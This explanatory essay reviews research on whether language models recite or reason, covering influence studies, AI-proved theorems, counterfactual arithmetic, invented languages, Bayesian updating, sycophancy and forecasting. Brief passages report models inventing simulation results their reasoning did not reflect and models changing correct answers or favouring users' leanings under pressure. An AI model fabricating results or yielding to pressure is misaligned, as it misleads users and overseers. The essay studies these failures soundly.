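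The documents that ranked highly for mathematics often showed how to do the calculation. For slope questions, one was a JavaScript function that computes $(y_2-y_1)/(x_2-x_1)$. Documents explaining the slope procedure appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, even though the numbers differed. This pattern did not appear for most factual questions, or for most control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning.

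Individual documents also had less influence on the mathematical answers than on the factual ones, relative to the amount of information in the response. This fits a model that learns a method from many examples. In the larger model, however, the top-ranked documents held a slightly bigger share of the total influence for mathematics than for facts, which fits less well because learning from many examples should spread the influence more widely. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, which would spread the influence for facts over many documents. They also say the difference may be noise. For the question where influence was most concentrated, the top document was unrelated to it.

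The study's main weakness is that it sampled only 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, which is a small part of the pretraining data. The models might have relied on rare documents outside the sample that contained the exact worked answers. But it would be odd for a model to need rare documents to multiply small numbers, and this wouldn't explain the shared influence among slope questions. The study provides good evidence that these two models used general procedures for school mathematics, but little evidence about harder reasoning. Ruis and colleagues accept that models can also retrieve answers that appear often enough in training.

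### Proofs that no one had written

A model can't copy a proof that nobody has written, but it is easy to overlook a proof that somebody has. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice-president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. As Live in the Future (2026) recounts, the keeper of a database of these problems soon pointed out that the model had found existing solutions in the literature.

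The local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991, is a much clearer case. Roughly, the conjecture is that waves can focus extremely sharply only briefly, so they are usually far less concentrated than in the worst case. Guth, Wang and Zhang proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. OpenAI's models proved it in every dimension on October 18, 2026, and the company published the proof eight days later with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The result also settles, in all dimensions, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room someone needs to turn a needle.

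A model could have answered that the conjecture was true by repeating what specialists expected, but it couldn't have copied this proof, because no proof for every dimension existed. In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that its system had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that a basic kind of logic problem has no algorithm much faster than exponential time. Yang (2026) reports in a Chinese news article, *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, that researchers widely accepted the hypothesis and hundreds of papers assumed it. A model that repeated this common view would have got the answer wrong.

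New proofs can still recombine known methods. Yang reports that the key to the local smoothing proof is a newly constructed auxiliary equation. But *OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture* (2026), which explains the proof in terms of harmonic analysis, also uses standard tools such as smooth cutoffs and convolution. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* describes the new arrangement of points as a clever modification of Erdős's grid, made by projecting a high-dimensional grid onto the plane. OpenAI quotes the mathematician Noga Alon praising the clever use of fairly sophisticated tools from algebraic number theory.

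Human mathematicians also build most new proofs from known tools, so recombining them doesn't distinguish a model from a human. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes of "clever new ideas" in the 372 papers that OpenAI released on October 6, but adds that mathematicians don't yet understand them.

Lean is a language for writing proofs in steps so basic that a computer can verify each one. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that the aim is to take expertise and persuasion out of the process. If a language model writes a proof that passes, people can trust the proof without knowing how the model found it. In the same way, anyone can check that 8,051 is 83 × 97 by multiplying, whether the person who found the factors used a method or guessed.

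A person still has to check that the statement in Lean is the one that mathematicians care about. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer found in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 42% of the October 6 results had complete Lean certificates, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A certificate may also cover only part of a result. In December, OpenAI posted six papers on spaces that have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. The papers state that there are infinitely many such spaces, but the proof that Lean accepted shows only that one exists (GeekRadar, *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?*, 2026).

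A checked proof justifies a result, but it may not record how the model reached that result. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI released the prompts for only ten of the October 6 results, along with compressed summaries of the model's attempts, which the company called "reasoning traces". A proof also may not help people understand why the result holds. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that one OpenAI paper explains the routine setup at length and then introduces the crucial step without comment. He adds that the Lean proof doesn't help him understand either.

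Most questions people ask chatbots have no equivalent of Lean to check the answers, so it matters much more whether the model's answer came from the evidence or from common opinion.

### Private data, approximations and the meaning of copying

Closed training data make even new results harder to interpret. In September 2026, OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been doing closely related work with Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic researcher. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that Buckmaster asked whether private material from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, could have played a role. OpenAI denied accessing the two researchers' specific user data, but Willison quotes Buckmaster as saying he asked about training and got no answer. Outsiders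 can search published papers for an earlier proof, but not private drafts or a company's training data.

Influence estimates are approximations, because calculating $H$ exactly is impossible for a model with billions of weights. Ruis and colleagues treated the layers as independent, held the attention mechanism fixed and ignored the effects of later training. They tested the method by removing influential documents from the data used to fine-tune a model and training it again. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random. This supports the method's rankings of documents, but only for fine-tuning, where the datasets are small enough for retraining.

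Researchers also haven't agreed on how to distinguish repeating a text from reusing what it teaches. The results of Morris and colleagues' measure depend on the reference model, which for ordinary text was a larger model trained on more data. If both models can recite Hamlet's soliloquy, the reference predicts it just as well, so the measure counts almost none of it as memorised, whereas an exact search would flag every line. Copyright law differs from both, since a near-verbatim copy can also infringe, as Lemley and Cooper point out.

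The slope formula shows why it is hard to tell whether a model is reciting. A model that applies the formula to two new points repeats it from its training text, but doesn't recite the answer, because the answer depends on the points. A model can also recite a procedure. If a question gives two points on a curve and asks how steep the curve is at one of them, the slope formula will usually give the wrong answer. A model that uses it anyway is following the usual pattern of questions that give two points.

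## Tasks whose correct answer differs from the familiar one

A model that uses the slope formula whenever a question gives two points will usually be right, so ordinary questions won't show whether its answers depend on the rest of the wording. Testing this requires questions where the usual response is wrong. An experimenter can create them by taking a task that models do well, changing one of its rules and stating the new rule in the prompt. The familiar answers will then be wrong, so a model can succeed consistently only if its answers depend on the stated rule.

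### Addition in base nine

People normally write numbers in base ten, where the 2 in 27 stands for two tens. In base nine it stands for two nines, and there is no digit 9, so 10 comes straight after 8. Suppose someone tells a model that all numbers are in base nine and asks it for 27 + 36.

1. The right-hand digits, 7 and 6, make thirteen, which is one nine and four left over. Write 4 and carry 1.
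2. The left-hand digits, 2 and 3, make 6 with the carried 1.

The correct answer is 64. A model that recites will give 63, the base-ten answer, which is far more common in its training text.

The experimenter has to choose sums whose answers differ between the two bases. Because nothing carries, 21 + 34 is 55 in both base nine and base ten, so a correct answer doesn't show which base the model used. Wrong answers are also worth examining, because an accuracy score counts them all as errors. An answer of 63 suggests that the model added in base ten, while 65 looks more like a slip in base nine.

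Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, describe the design by writing a task as a function $f_w(x)$, where $x$ is the input and $w$ is the set of conditions that the task assumes. Ordinary tests change $x$ and leave $w$ alone. Wu and colleagues change $w$:

$$f_{\text{base ten}}(27, 36) = 63, \qquad f_{\text{base nine}}(27, 36) = 64.$$

They call the altered version a counterfactual task. A model with a general method of adding should do about as well in one base as in the other if the two are equally hard.

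A model might also fail because it misread the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added a much easier question that depends on the same rule, such as which number comes after 18 in base nine (the answer is 20).

### Results from 2023 and 2024

Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and Google's PaLM 2 11 tasks whose correct answers differ from the familiar ones. On two-digit addition, GPT-4 scored 100% in base ten and 23.4% in base nine. It got 90% of the easier base-nine questions right, so it had mostly understood the rule. When told to think step by step, it scored 38.6% in base nine. Claude's score fell from 99.8% in base ten to 0.2% in base nine, but it also failed about half of the easier questions, so its score is harder to interpret.

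GPT-4's scores in other bases suggest that its low score in base nine had more to do with unfamiliarity than difficulty. Without step-by-step prompting, it scored 82.3% in base eight and 63% in base sixteen, both of which programmers use, but 38.4% in base eleven. A general method of carrying works the same way in base eight as in base nine, so difficulty can't easily explain the gap of nearly 60 points between them.

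GPT-4's low score in base nine understated its ability. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, it got 88.4% of the sums right. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum, and that the same model can do some of both.

In a chess task, GPT-4 had to judge whether a four-move opening was legal when the knights and bishops had swapped starting positions. It could always say where the pieces started, but its accuracy with step-by-step prompting was only 53.6%, compared with 87.8% on the normal board and 50% for guessing. In another task, it had to work out what a program would print in a version of Python that numbers the items in a list from one instead of zero. Its accuracy fell from 73.5% in normal Python to 24.8%.

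The drop was smaller in logic, from 98.8% to 82.7%, when the researchers rewrote premises to contradict common sense. If the rewriting only replaced a word, such as "dogs" with "headphones", a model could have changed it back and solved the familiar version. On the original arguments, models were right more often when the correct verdict matched their judgment of whether the conclusion was true. This suggests that they sometimes ignored the premises and judged only the conclusion, which is close to repeating common opinion.

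A test can also keep the rule the same and change how likely the correct answer is as a piece of text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argue that because models learn by predicting text, they should make more mistakes when the right answer is improbable text. One of their tasks is rot-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. "Gur zng fng ba gur png" decodes to "The mat sat on the cat". Every letter has exactly one correct decoding, but a model that relies on familiar wording may answer "The cat sat on the mat". McCoy and colleagues add that models are more impressive when seen as next-word predictors, since it is remarkable that such systems can decode rot-13 at all.

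Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made controlled changes to problems like those in GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics questions, and found that strong scores could fall. Unlike changing the base, this test keeps the rules of arithmetic the same and changes only the particular problem. A fall suggests that part of the original score came from familiarity with the published questions. The model may still have a method, but an unreliable one that works better on problems it has seen.

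These scores are now mainly of historical interest. The models that proved new theorems in 2026 can clearly produce long correct answers that no existing text contains, so two-digit sums in base nine would be a poor test of their abilities. But a model that can work out the correct answer can still give the familiar one when a question closely resembles a common one. Testing for this requires newly altered questions, since models may have trained on the published ones.

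### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Researchers can also make a puzzle larger until models fail. *The Illusion of Thinking*, an Apple paper (Shojaee et al., 2025), did this by varying the number of disks, checkers, blocks or passengers crossing a river. It compared reasoning models, such as DeepSeek's R1, with similar models that don't write a long chain of thought, such as DeepSeek's V3.

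On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both scored zero on the largest. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models' accuracy collapses later, on larger puzzles, but that they have the same "fundamental limitations" as ordinary models.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote according to the paper's acknowledgments, disputes this conclusion, arguing that the scoring counted a limit on how much a model can write as an inability to reason. It also points out that some of the puzzles had no solution, so no model could have passed them.

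In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of $N$ disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^N - 1$ moves, which is 127 for seven disks and 32,767 for fifteen. A model that has to list every move can reach its output limit before finishing, even if it could have produced the remaining moves correctly.

Small errors also add up. If a model gets each move right with probability $p$, and its mistakes are independent, it completes the whole list correctly with probability

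$$p^{\,2^N-1}.$$

With $p = 0.999$, that is about 88% for seven disks, 36% for ten and under 2% for twelve. Accuracy would fall almost to zero even though the model used the same method and had the same error rate on every move. A collapse in the score therefore doesn't show that the reasoning changed or stopped.

The *Comment* also argues that the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, a short rule gives every move, whereas a puzzle with a ten-move solution may require a search through many dead ends. The *Comment* recommends accepting other forms of answer, which could include a short program that prints the moves, to separate knowing a procedure from carrying it out.

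Asking for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi would get around the limit on length, but the model could again recite its answer, because such programs appear in many textbooks. A better test would be to change the puzzle's rules and then ask for a program.

I think the *Comment* is right that zero accuracy on the largest puzzles isn't evidence of a fundamental limit. But it doesn't explain every failure, because neither a limit on output nor impossibility can account for failure on a puzzle with a short solution. We can't learn much about recitation from either paper, because making a puzzle bigger doesn't create a familiar wrong answer for the model to give.

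### Describing an invented language

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test of the parrot claim in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*. They described the rules of invented languages to models and asked them to write or translate, without showing them any correct outputs. They tested what they call the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis, that superficial patterns, such as which tokens tend to occur together, can explain everything a model does. They chose rules that make the correct output look very unlike normal text, and avoided rules that relied heavily on other skills such as counting.

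They used five model settings:

- GPT-4o, although the paper's table of model details lists the older GPT-4
- Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, writing a chain of thought first
- the same Qwen model with that "thinking" mode switched off
- OLMo 2 32B
- Llama 3 70B in its base form, which Meta had pretrained but not trained to follow instructions.

The researchers collected 50 outputs from each setting for each rule and reported results for seven rules, for a total of 1,750 outputs. They wrote three versions of each prompt to reduce the effect of any particular phrasing, though a copying error left one rule with only two.

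One test compared stories written from three prompts. The first asked for an ordinary English story. The second listed letter pairs that are rare in English, such as QJ and VX, and said they could form the words of a new language, but asked for a story in English. The third gave the same list and asked for a story in the new language. If models simply echo unusual text from the prompt, the rare pairs should be about equally common in the outputs from the second and third prompts.

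**Double verbs.** In this version of English, every clause has an extra, irrelevant verb ending in "-qw". A stricter version also requires the two verbs to be unrelated in meaning, as in "The sun rose studyqw over the horizon." Verbs close together in normal text usually have related meanings, so following the stricter rule means breaking a strong habit.

**Translation.** One task was to translate two sentences, meaning "Mary spoke to her mother. Her mother smiled", from one invented language into another. The languages use the same verb endings with different meanings:

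| Ending | Meaning in the first language | Meaning in the second |
|---|---|---|
| -qw | past | future |
| -jx | present | past |
| -kz | future | present |

"Smiled" is "qtoqw" in the first language, but "qtoqw" means "will smile" in the second, so a model that copies the word unchanged gets the tense wrong. The correct translation is "qtojx". The model also has to change the word order and express "Mary's mother" as roughly "she-before-Mary". The prompt imposes about 15 constraints in total.

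The other translation task replaces words with digits and punctuation. The prompt spells out the numbers, saying for instance that the digit for "eight" means "cat", so the model can't copy the symbols it needs. "Her mother's cat was happy" becomes 354075608095!-, which breaks down as follows:

- 354 is "her": 3 for a pronoun, 5 for female and 4 for possession.
- 756 is "mother's": 7 for a male parent, 5 to make it female and 6 for possession.
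- 8 is "cat", and 95! is "was happy": 9 for "be", 5 for the past and an exclamation mark for a positive feeling.
- The zeros are spaces, and the dash ends the sentence.

### What the five settings produced

The table gives the median results from Zimmerman and colleagues. The story column shows the share of adjacent letter pairs that came from the rare list, first when the prompt asked for English and then when it asked for the new language. Verb similarity is close to 1 when the paired verbs have nearly the same meaning. The last two columns compare short runs of characters in each translation with those in the correct answer, from 0 when they share none to 1 for a perfect match.

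| Setting | Rare pairs: English → new language | Verb similarity: basic → stricter rule | Translation into letters | Translation into digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, thinking | 2.1% → 62.9% | 0.91 → 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.2% → 56.6% | 0.91 → 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| Qwen, no thinking | 4.2% → 39.6% | 0.90 → 0.22 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| OLMo | 0.6% → 70.7% | 0.90 → 0.18 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Llama | 0% → 0.04% | 0.87 → 0.34 | 0.39 | 0 |

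For the stories, the researchers first removed extra material, such as repeated instructions, from the outputs of GPT-4o, OLMo and Qwen with thinking. The other two rows use the raw output.

In every setting except Llama, the models used the rare letter pairs far more when the prompt asked for the new language. Seeing the list still had a small effect on the English stories. Llama showed no reliable difference between the two conditions.

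In all five settings, the models chose verbs much less similar to the original under the stricter rule. This is good evidence that the instruction affected their choices, because it didn't supply any particular verbs to copy. The models were still far from perfect. One GPT-4o output, "The king lovedqw sleep his daughter dearly", adds an unrelated verb but puts the ending on the wrong one, a mistake the similarity score doesn't catch. The basic rule also asked for an irrelevant verb, yet models usually added one that meant nearly the same as the original, which suggests that they still tended strongly to keep related verbs together.

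Only Qwen with thinking did well on the digit translation. It sometimes matched the answer exactly, and several of its other attempts left out only the 4 that turns "she" into "her". GPT-4o often left English words such as "cat" among the digits. OLMo and Llama did no better than random strings of the permitted characters. Qwen's median score fell from 0.65 to 0.05 when thinking was off, with the same weights. That fits the theory that writing out the reasoning helps with tasks with many interdependent steps.

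The results for translation into letters are weaker evidence than they look. Zimmerman and colleagues report that the outputs in all five settings were closer to the correct answer than random strings were. But a model could do better than a random string by copying "Mary" and other fragments from the prompt, and several of Llama's outputs began by repeating the original sentences. Comparing each translation with the untranslated text would have been a better test. The digit task avoids this problem, and its exact matches are the strongest evidence in the study.

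The paper goes too far when it says that the strong parrot hypothesis fails even for base models. Llama was the only base model tested, and the evidence that it followed the rules comes mainly from the double verbs, where it produced far fewer marked verbs than the other settings did. The case against the hypothesis is much stronger for models with further training.

### Checks for exposure and the limits of the experiment

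A model could have passed without following the instructions if its training text had contained the same puzzles. Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight collections of training text, including data used for OLMo models, for phrases from their prompts and answers. The only non-generic search phrase they found was a paraphrase of the rule that zero stands for a space, which appeared in an embroidery software manual and a forum question about email links.

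They also used a simple program that predicts the next token by finding the longest matching run of text in each collection. In 12 versions of the translation prompts, its top prediction was part of the correct continuation only once, so the correct translations were probably not common continuations of familiar text.

The search can't rule out that GPT-4o or Qwen saw the puzzles in training, because their training data are private. During early testing, ChatGPT seemed to recall fragments of a rule weeks after seeing it. The researchers think it very unlikely that their puzzles reached the tested models through that testing, but they can't exclude it.

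Zimmerman and colleagues argue that some models sometimes produce outputs that superficial patterns can't explain. A few clear successes are enough to show this. The researchers don't claim to have shown human-like understanding, or even reasoning. Because they looked only at outputs, they can't tell whether a model that failed had represented the rule incorrectly, or had represented it correctly but failed to produce such unusual text.

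The experiment tested models released between 2023 and April 2025, so their failures on the digit language don't show how well the best models of late 2026 would do.

### Whether following instructions is just another pattern

If a model answers 63 when the prompt specifies base ten and 64 for the same sum when it specifies base nine, and does equally well on many other sums, the instruction must have affected its answers. This doesn't show how the model found them. Base nine has only 72 two-digit numbers, so in principle a model could memorise every sum of two of them. Ten-digit numbers form roughly $10^{19}$ pairs, far too many for any training text to contain. A model that reliably added random pairs of that length would need some general procedure.

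That procedure might be to convert the numbers to base ten, add them and convert the result back. Wu and colleagues say that shortcuts like this may make some counterfactual tests overestimate a model's flexibility. The concern is fair if the test is meant to show whether the model has one abstract method that works in every base. But a model that converts this way isn't reciting the answer, since it has to recognise that the numbers need converting and convert them correctly.

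Failure is harder to interpret because an unfamiliar task may also be more difficult. A musician asked for a note of a familiar melody in a new key might remember the note in the usual key, then shift it to the new one. The extra step could lead to more mistakes even if the musician understood everything. Wu and colleagues suggest that people can generally adapt to such changes if they have enough time. If a model has to answer immediately, doing worse at a changed task is not enough to show that it only recites.

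A sceptic can accept all the successes and reply that following instructions is itself a pattern in the training text. Models have seen many instructions followed by suitable responses, and many invented languages. Zimmerman and colleagues searched one OLMo collection and found more than 400,000 matches for "conlang" or "constructed language", though they didn't find their own rules.

Zimmerman and colleagues agree that instruction following is a learned pattern, but argue that the pattern has to be abstract. Someone who generally follows instructions can't follow one in a language they don't know, because they also need to represent what that instruction asks for. A habit of responding to instructions wouldn't be enough for a model to work out that "qtoqw" must become "qtojx".

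This seems like a good answer to the claim that models only repeat text. If "pattern matching" includes taking a new rule from a prompt and applying it to new material, then calling a model a pattern matcher doesn't imply that it will give the familiar answer.

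## Changing the evidence to see whether the answer changes

A model that follows a new rule may still ignore new facts. In the drug example, swapping the trial figures shows whether the answer changes in the right direction, but the answer could still move too little or too much. Bayes' rule gives the right amount. For a claim $H$ and a piece of evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)} \times \frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}.$$

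The new odds that a claim is true equal the old odds, called the prior, multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

### A coin and a record of its tosses

Suppose someone finds a coin and knows nothing about how often it lands heads. If they treat every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, Bayes' rule makes the probability of heads on the next toss

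$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

If every bias of a coin is equally likely at the start, the probability that the next toss lands heads is 0.5 before any tosses. After eight heads in ten tosses, it is 9/12, or 0.75. A model that ignores the record will still answer 0.5. A model that overreacts might answer 0.95, which would be right after eighteen heads in a row.

Two models that give the same answer can also respond differently to new evidence. Their current answer doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. For example, the estimated probability of heads is 0.5 after one head in two tosses, and also after twenty heads in forty. If the next sixteen tosses include twelve heads, the estimate should rise to 0.70 for the shorter record but only to 0.57 for the longer one.

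Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured this in nine open models with between 8 and 397 billion weights. They call the prediction a model gives now the content of its belief, and the number of new tosses that the prediction is worth its weight. They gave the models either a record of up to 64 tosses, written out as H's and T's, or a summary of how many had landed each way. Under Bayes' rule these are the same evidence. They then added the same new tosses to both, usually sixteen, and fitted

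$$p_{\text{after}} = c + a\pi + S\kappa,$$

where $\pi$ is the share of heads in the old evidence and $\kappa$ the share in the new. The number $a$ measures how much the answer still depends on the old tosses, and $S$ how much it depends on the new ones. With sixteen new tosses, the weight is $16a/S$. For an ideal observer of 64 tosses, $a$ is 64/82 and $S$ is 16/82, so the weight is 64.

The nine models counted the 64 tosses as 20 to 53 tosses when given a record of them and as 9 to 151 when given a summary. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest, and the two extremes for summaries came from Qwen3.5-397B and Qwen3.8-27B. If half of the original 64 tosses were heads and twelve of the next sixteen were, the answer should go from 0.50 to 0.55. Counting the original tosses as nine would move it to 0.65, and counting them as 151 would move it only to 0.52.

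In a more direct test, Li and colleagues chose records and summaries that had led a model to nearly the same estimate, then added the same sixteen tosses to each. In four of six models, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the record. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after the record as after the summary. In Qwen3-32B, it moved about the same distance after both.

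The layout of the tosses and the wording of the question also affected the answers. New tosses changed Llama-3.1-8B's prediction for the next toss when they began on a new line, but had no effect when they continued the line of a 64-toss record. For Qwen3.5-397B, the summary was worth 9 tosses when the model was asked how many of the next hundred tosses would be heads, and 25 when it was asked for the probability that the next toss would be heads.

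Li and colleagues suggest that these models keep no count of the evidence behind an answer and work it out again from the text each time. Written reasoning from three of the models supports this. When they reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total, even when they had miscounted. They then treated the 64 tosses as worth 58 to 67, whether given as a summary or a record. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, though Claude's reasoning can't be switched off. GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record.

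The researchers also changed activations directly, so that a model predicted heads as if it had seen a different record of tosses. In two models with 8 billion weights, sixteen new tosses removed most of the effect, while a neutral passage of the same length left it in place. In Qwen3.8-27B, the belief created this way lasted about as well as one formed from actual tosses.

Coin tosses are much simpler than most evidence, but the result matters for chatbots that summarise long conversations to save space. A model may give the same answer from the summary as from the full conversation, but then react quite differently to the user's next message. Because the error can go in either direction, no fixed correction would remove it.

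### Too little movement or too much

Other studies disagree about which way models usually err. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tested models that had only been through pretraining. In one example, a speaker's favourite author is either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is a sentence saying that the speaker prefers reading social observers. The researchers measured the probability a model gave each author before and after that sentence, and the probability it gave the sentence after each author's name. Bayes' rule determines how these probabilities should be related, whichever author the model favoured at first.

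Larger models came closer to the change that their own probabilities implied, but all of them changed too little. In the ten models the paper tabulates, the typical change was 30% to 48% of the implied size, and it was in the right direction 64% to 76% of the time. Imran and colleagues link the shortfall to how improbable their evidence sentences were as text, so it may partly reflect the method. The largest model they tested had under 15 billion parameters.

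In studies of models used for science, the models instead changed their beliefs too much in response to evidence. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) had reasoning models choose experiments, and estimated their beliefs both from their written reasoning and from their choices. The two estimates agreed well, and both moved further after new data than a rational agent's beliefs would. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) gave a model with a strong prior in favour of a hypothesis 25 facts supporting it and 25 against it. The model's probability for the hypothesis fell to 0.51, as if it had started with no prior, whereas a Bayesian calculation gave 0.74.

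These results don't necessarily conflict, since Li and colleagues found that the same model can give the same evidence too much or too little weight depending on how the text presents it. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) found that models also tend to change an answer when someone withdraws evidence for it, even if the remaining evidence still justifies it. In the intensive-care study described earlier, Zeng and Zhang found that when showing a model its previous judgment changed its estimate, the error grew more often than it shrank.

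Written reasoning also helps a great deal here. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented families of proteins and experiments for telling them apart, so no training text could contain the answers. They gave models the prior and the full probabilities, so the models could calculate the correct answer. Without reasoning, every model's final probability for the true protein was at least 30 percentage points below an ideal Bayesian agent's. With reasoning, recent open models came close to the exact answer, and their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes.

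In a harder version, no formula gives the answer, so the model needs to run a simulation. Models identified this need but had no way to run one. Some reported made-up simulation results, so their stated reasoning didn't match what had happened. Once Gemini 2.5 Pro could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal agent.

Filbry and colleagues also checked whether models' probabilities were consistent with each other. For example, a film can't be more likely to score above 95% with critics than above 90%. When the researchers asked related questions in separate chats, they usually found contradictions in more than half the cases. In a single chat, the rate was 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 3% for Gemma 4. This fits the idea that a model forms its beliefs from the text in its context rather than looking them up in a fixed store.

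### When the prompt contradicts the model's memory

A model may keep to a fact it memorised in training even when the prompt contradicts it. To test for this, the experimenter asks a question with no context to get the model's remembered answer, adds a passage that contradicts that answer, and asks again. The new answer matches the remembered one, the passage, or neither. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) sets out these steps for code generation.

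How often models follow passages that contradict their memory varies widely with the passages supplied. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares several earlier studies. Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced names in existing passages, and models answered from memory 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages written to support the false answer, and models followed them 96% of the time. Chen and colleagues (2022) supplied 50 to 100 passages at once, and models answered from memory in under 3.6% of cases.

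Part of this variation is reasonable. Swapping names can produce text that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome, on the banks of the Seine, and a careful reader would suspect a mistake. Suppose a model gives a 99.9% probability that the tower is in Paris, and a passage like this one is a hundred times more likely to say "Rome" if the tower is in Rome than if it is in Paris. The passage raises the odds on Rome from 1:999 to 100:999, a probability of about 9%, so the model should still answer "Paris". Answering from memory is a failure when the passage is reliable enough to outweigh memory, or when the question asks what the passage says.

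The opposite failure now looks at least as serious. *Three Regimes* reports a study by Sun and colleagues in which GPT-5.2 answered questions that called for its own knowledge. Its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt included plausible text that conflicted with the right answer. This is strong evidence against the idea that models only repeat what they memorised, but it also shows that misleading text in a prompt can make their answers unreliable.

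*MillStone* (2025) summarises a study by Su and colleagues, who assembled 533,000 claims with evidence for them. Models readily accepted outside evidence but preferred evidence that agreed with what they had already learned. Larger models also favoured the evidence that came last, although the order of independent pieces of evidence shouldn't matter.

### When the user disagrees

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user regardless of the evidence. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) distinguishes regressive sycophancy, where user pressure changes a right answer to a wrong one, from progressive sycophancy, where it changes a wrong answer to a right one. A model that accepts every objection will correct many of its mistakes, so researchers need to measure how often each type occurs to tell whether the model's answers depend on the merits of the objections.

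*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) recounts an often-quoted finding by Laban and colleagues that models changed 46% of their answers when asked only "are you sure?", averaged over ten models and seven tasks. The question contains no facts about the subject, so changes on that scale are hard to justify, though some may have come from models that were guessing. The paper also cites work showing that sycophancy rates change substantially when the user's input is a question rather than an assertion, so a single percentage is hard to interpret without the wording that produced it.

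To control for guessing, *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) keeps only questions that a model answers correctly even when the options change places. It then counts how often a user's wrong opinion changes the answer. In all three models tested, the answer changed more often when the user gave the opinion over several rounds.

A user's opinion can be real evidence, so a model should sometimes adjust its confidence in response. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer to a yes-or-no question, and a user who is right 70% of the time on such questions disagrees. The odds on the model's answer fall from 4:1 to 12:7, or about 63%, so the model should become less confident but keep its answer. If the user then repeats the opinion without giving a reason, the model's confidence should stay the same. A shift after repetition is therefore stronger evidence of a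 problem than a single change of mind. *BASIL* (2025) applies this principle by comparing a model's new probability with the one that Bayes' rule gives from the model's own earlier estimates.

The widest recent measurement, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), asked 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1, for advice on decisions where people already leaned one way. Every model gave more considerations for the person's leaning than against it, whichever side the person started on, and newer models were no better or worse than older ones. This doesn't show that the models would accept a false statement of fact, and sometimes the person's leaning will be the better choice. A user's opinion can also sway a model that never mentions it, and hint tests are designed to detect this.

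### Questions about the future

A model can't answer a forecasting question by recalling the outcome from its training text, because the event hasn't happened yet. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which bots built on language models answer some of the same questions as its professional forecasters. One question in spring 2026 was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

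The comparison is between a team of bots and a team of professionals. For the spring round, Metaculus says it chose the ten bots that scored best on questions the professionals didn't answer, then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. Metaculus' own bots received summaries of recent news with each question.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals beat the bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. The summer difference is tiny compared with the variation between questions (p = 0.935), so it shows neither which team was better nor that they were equal. In the individual rankings, four of the ten professionals finished above every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored about 12 points below the professionals.

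Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems. The Metaculus results support the claim that AI forecasters equal the best humans better than the claim that they beat them.

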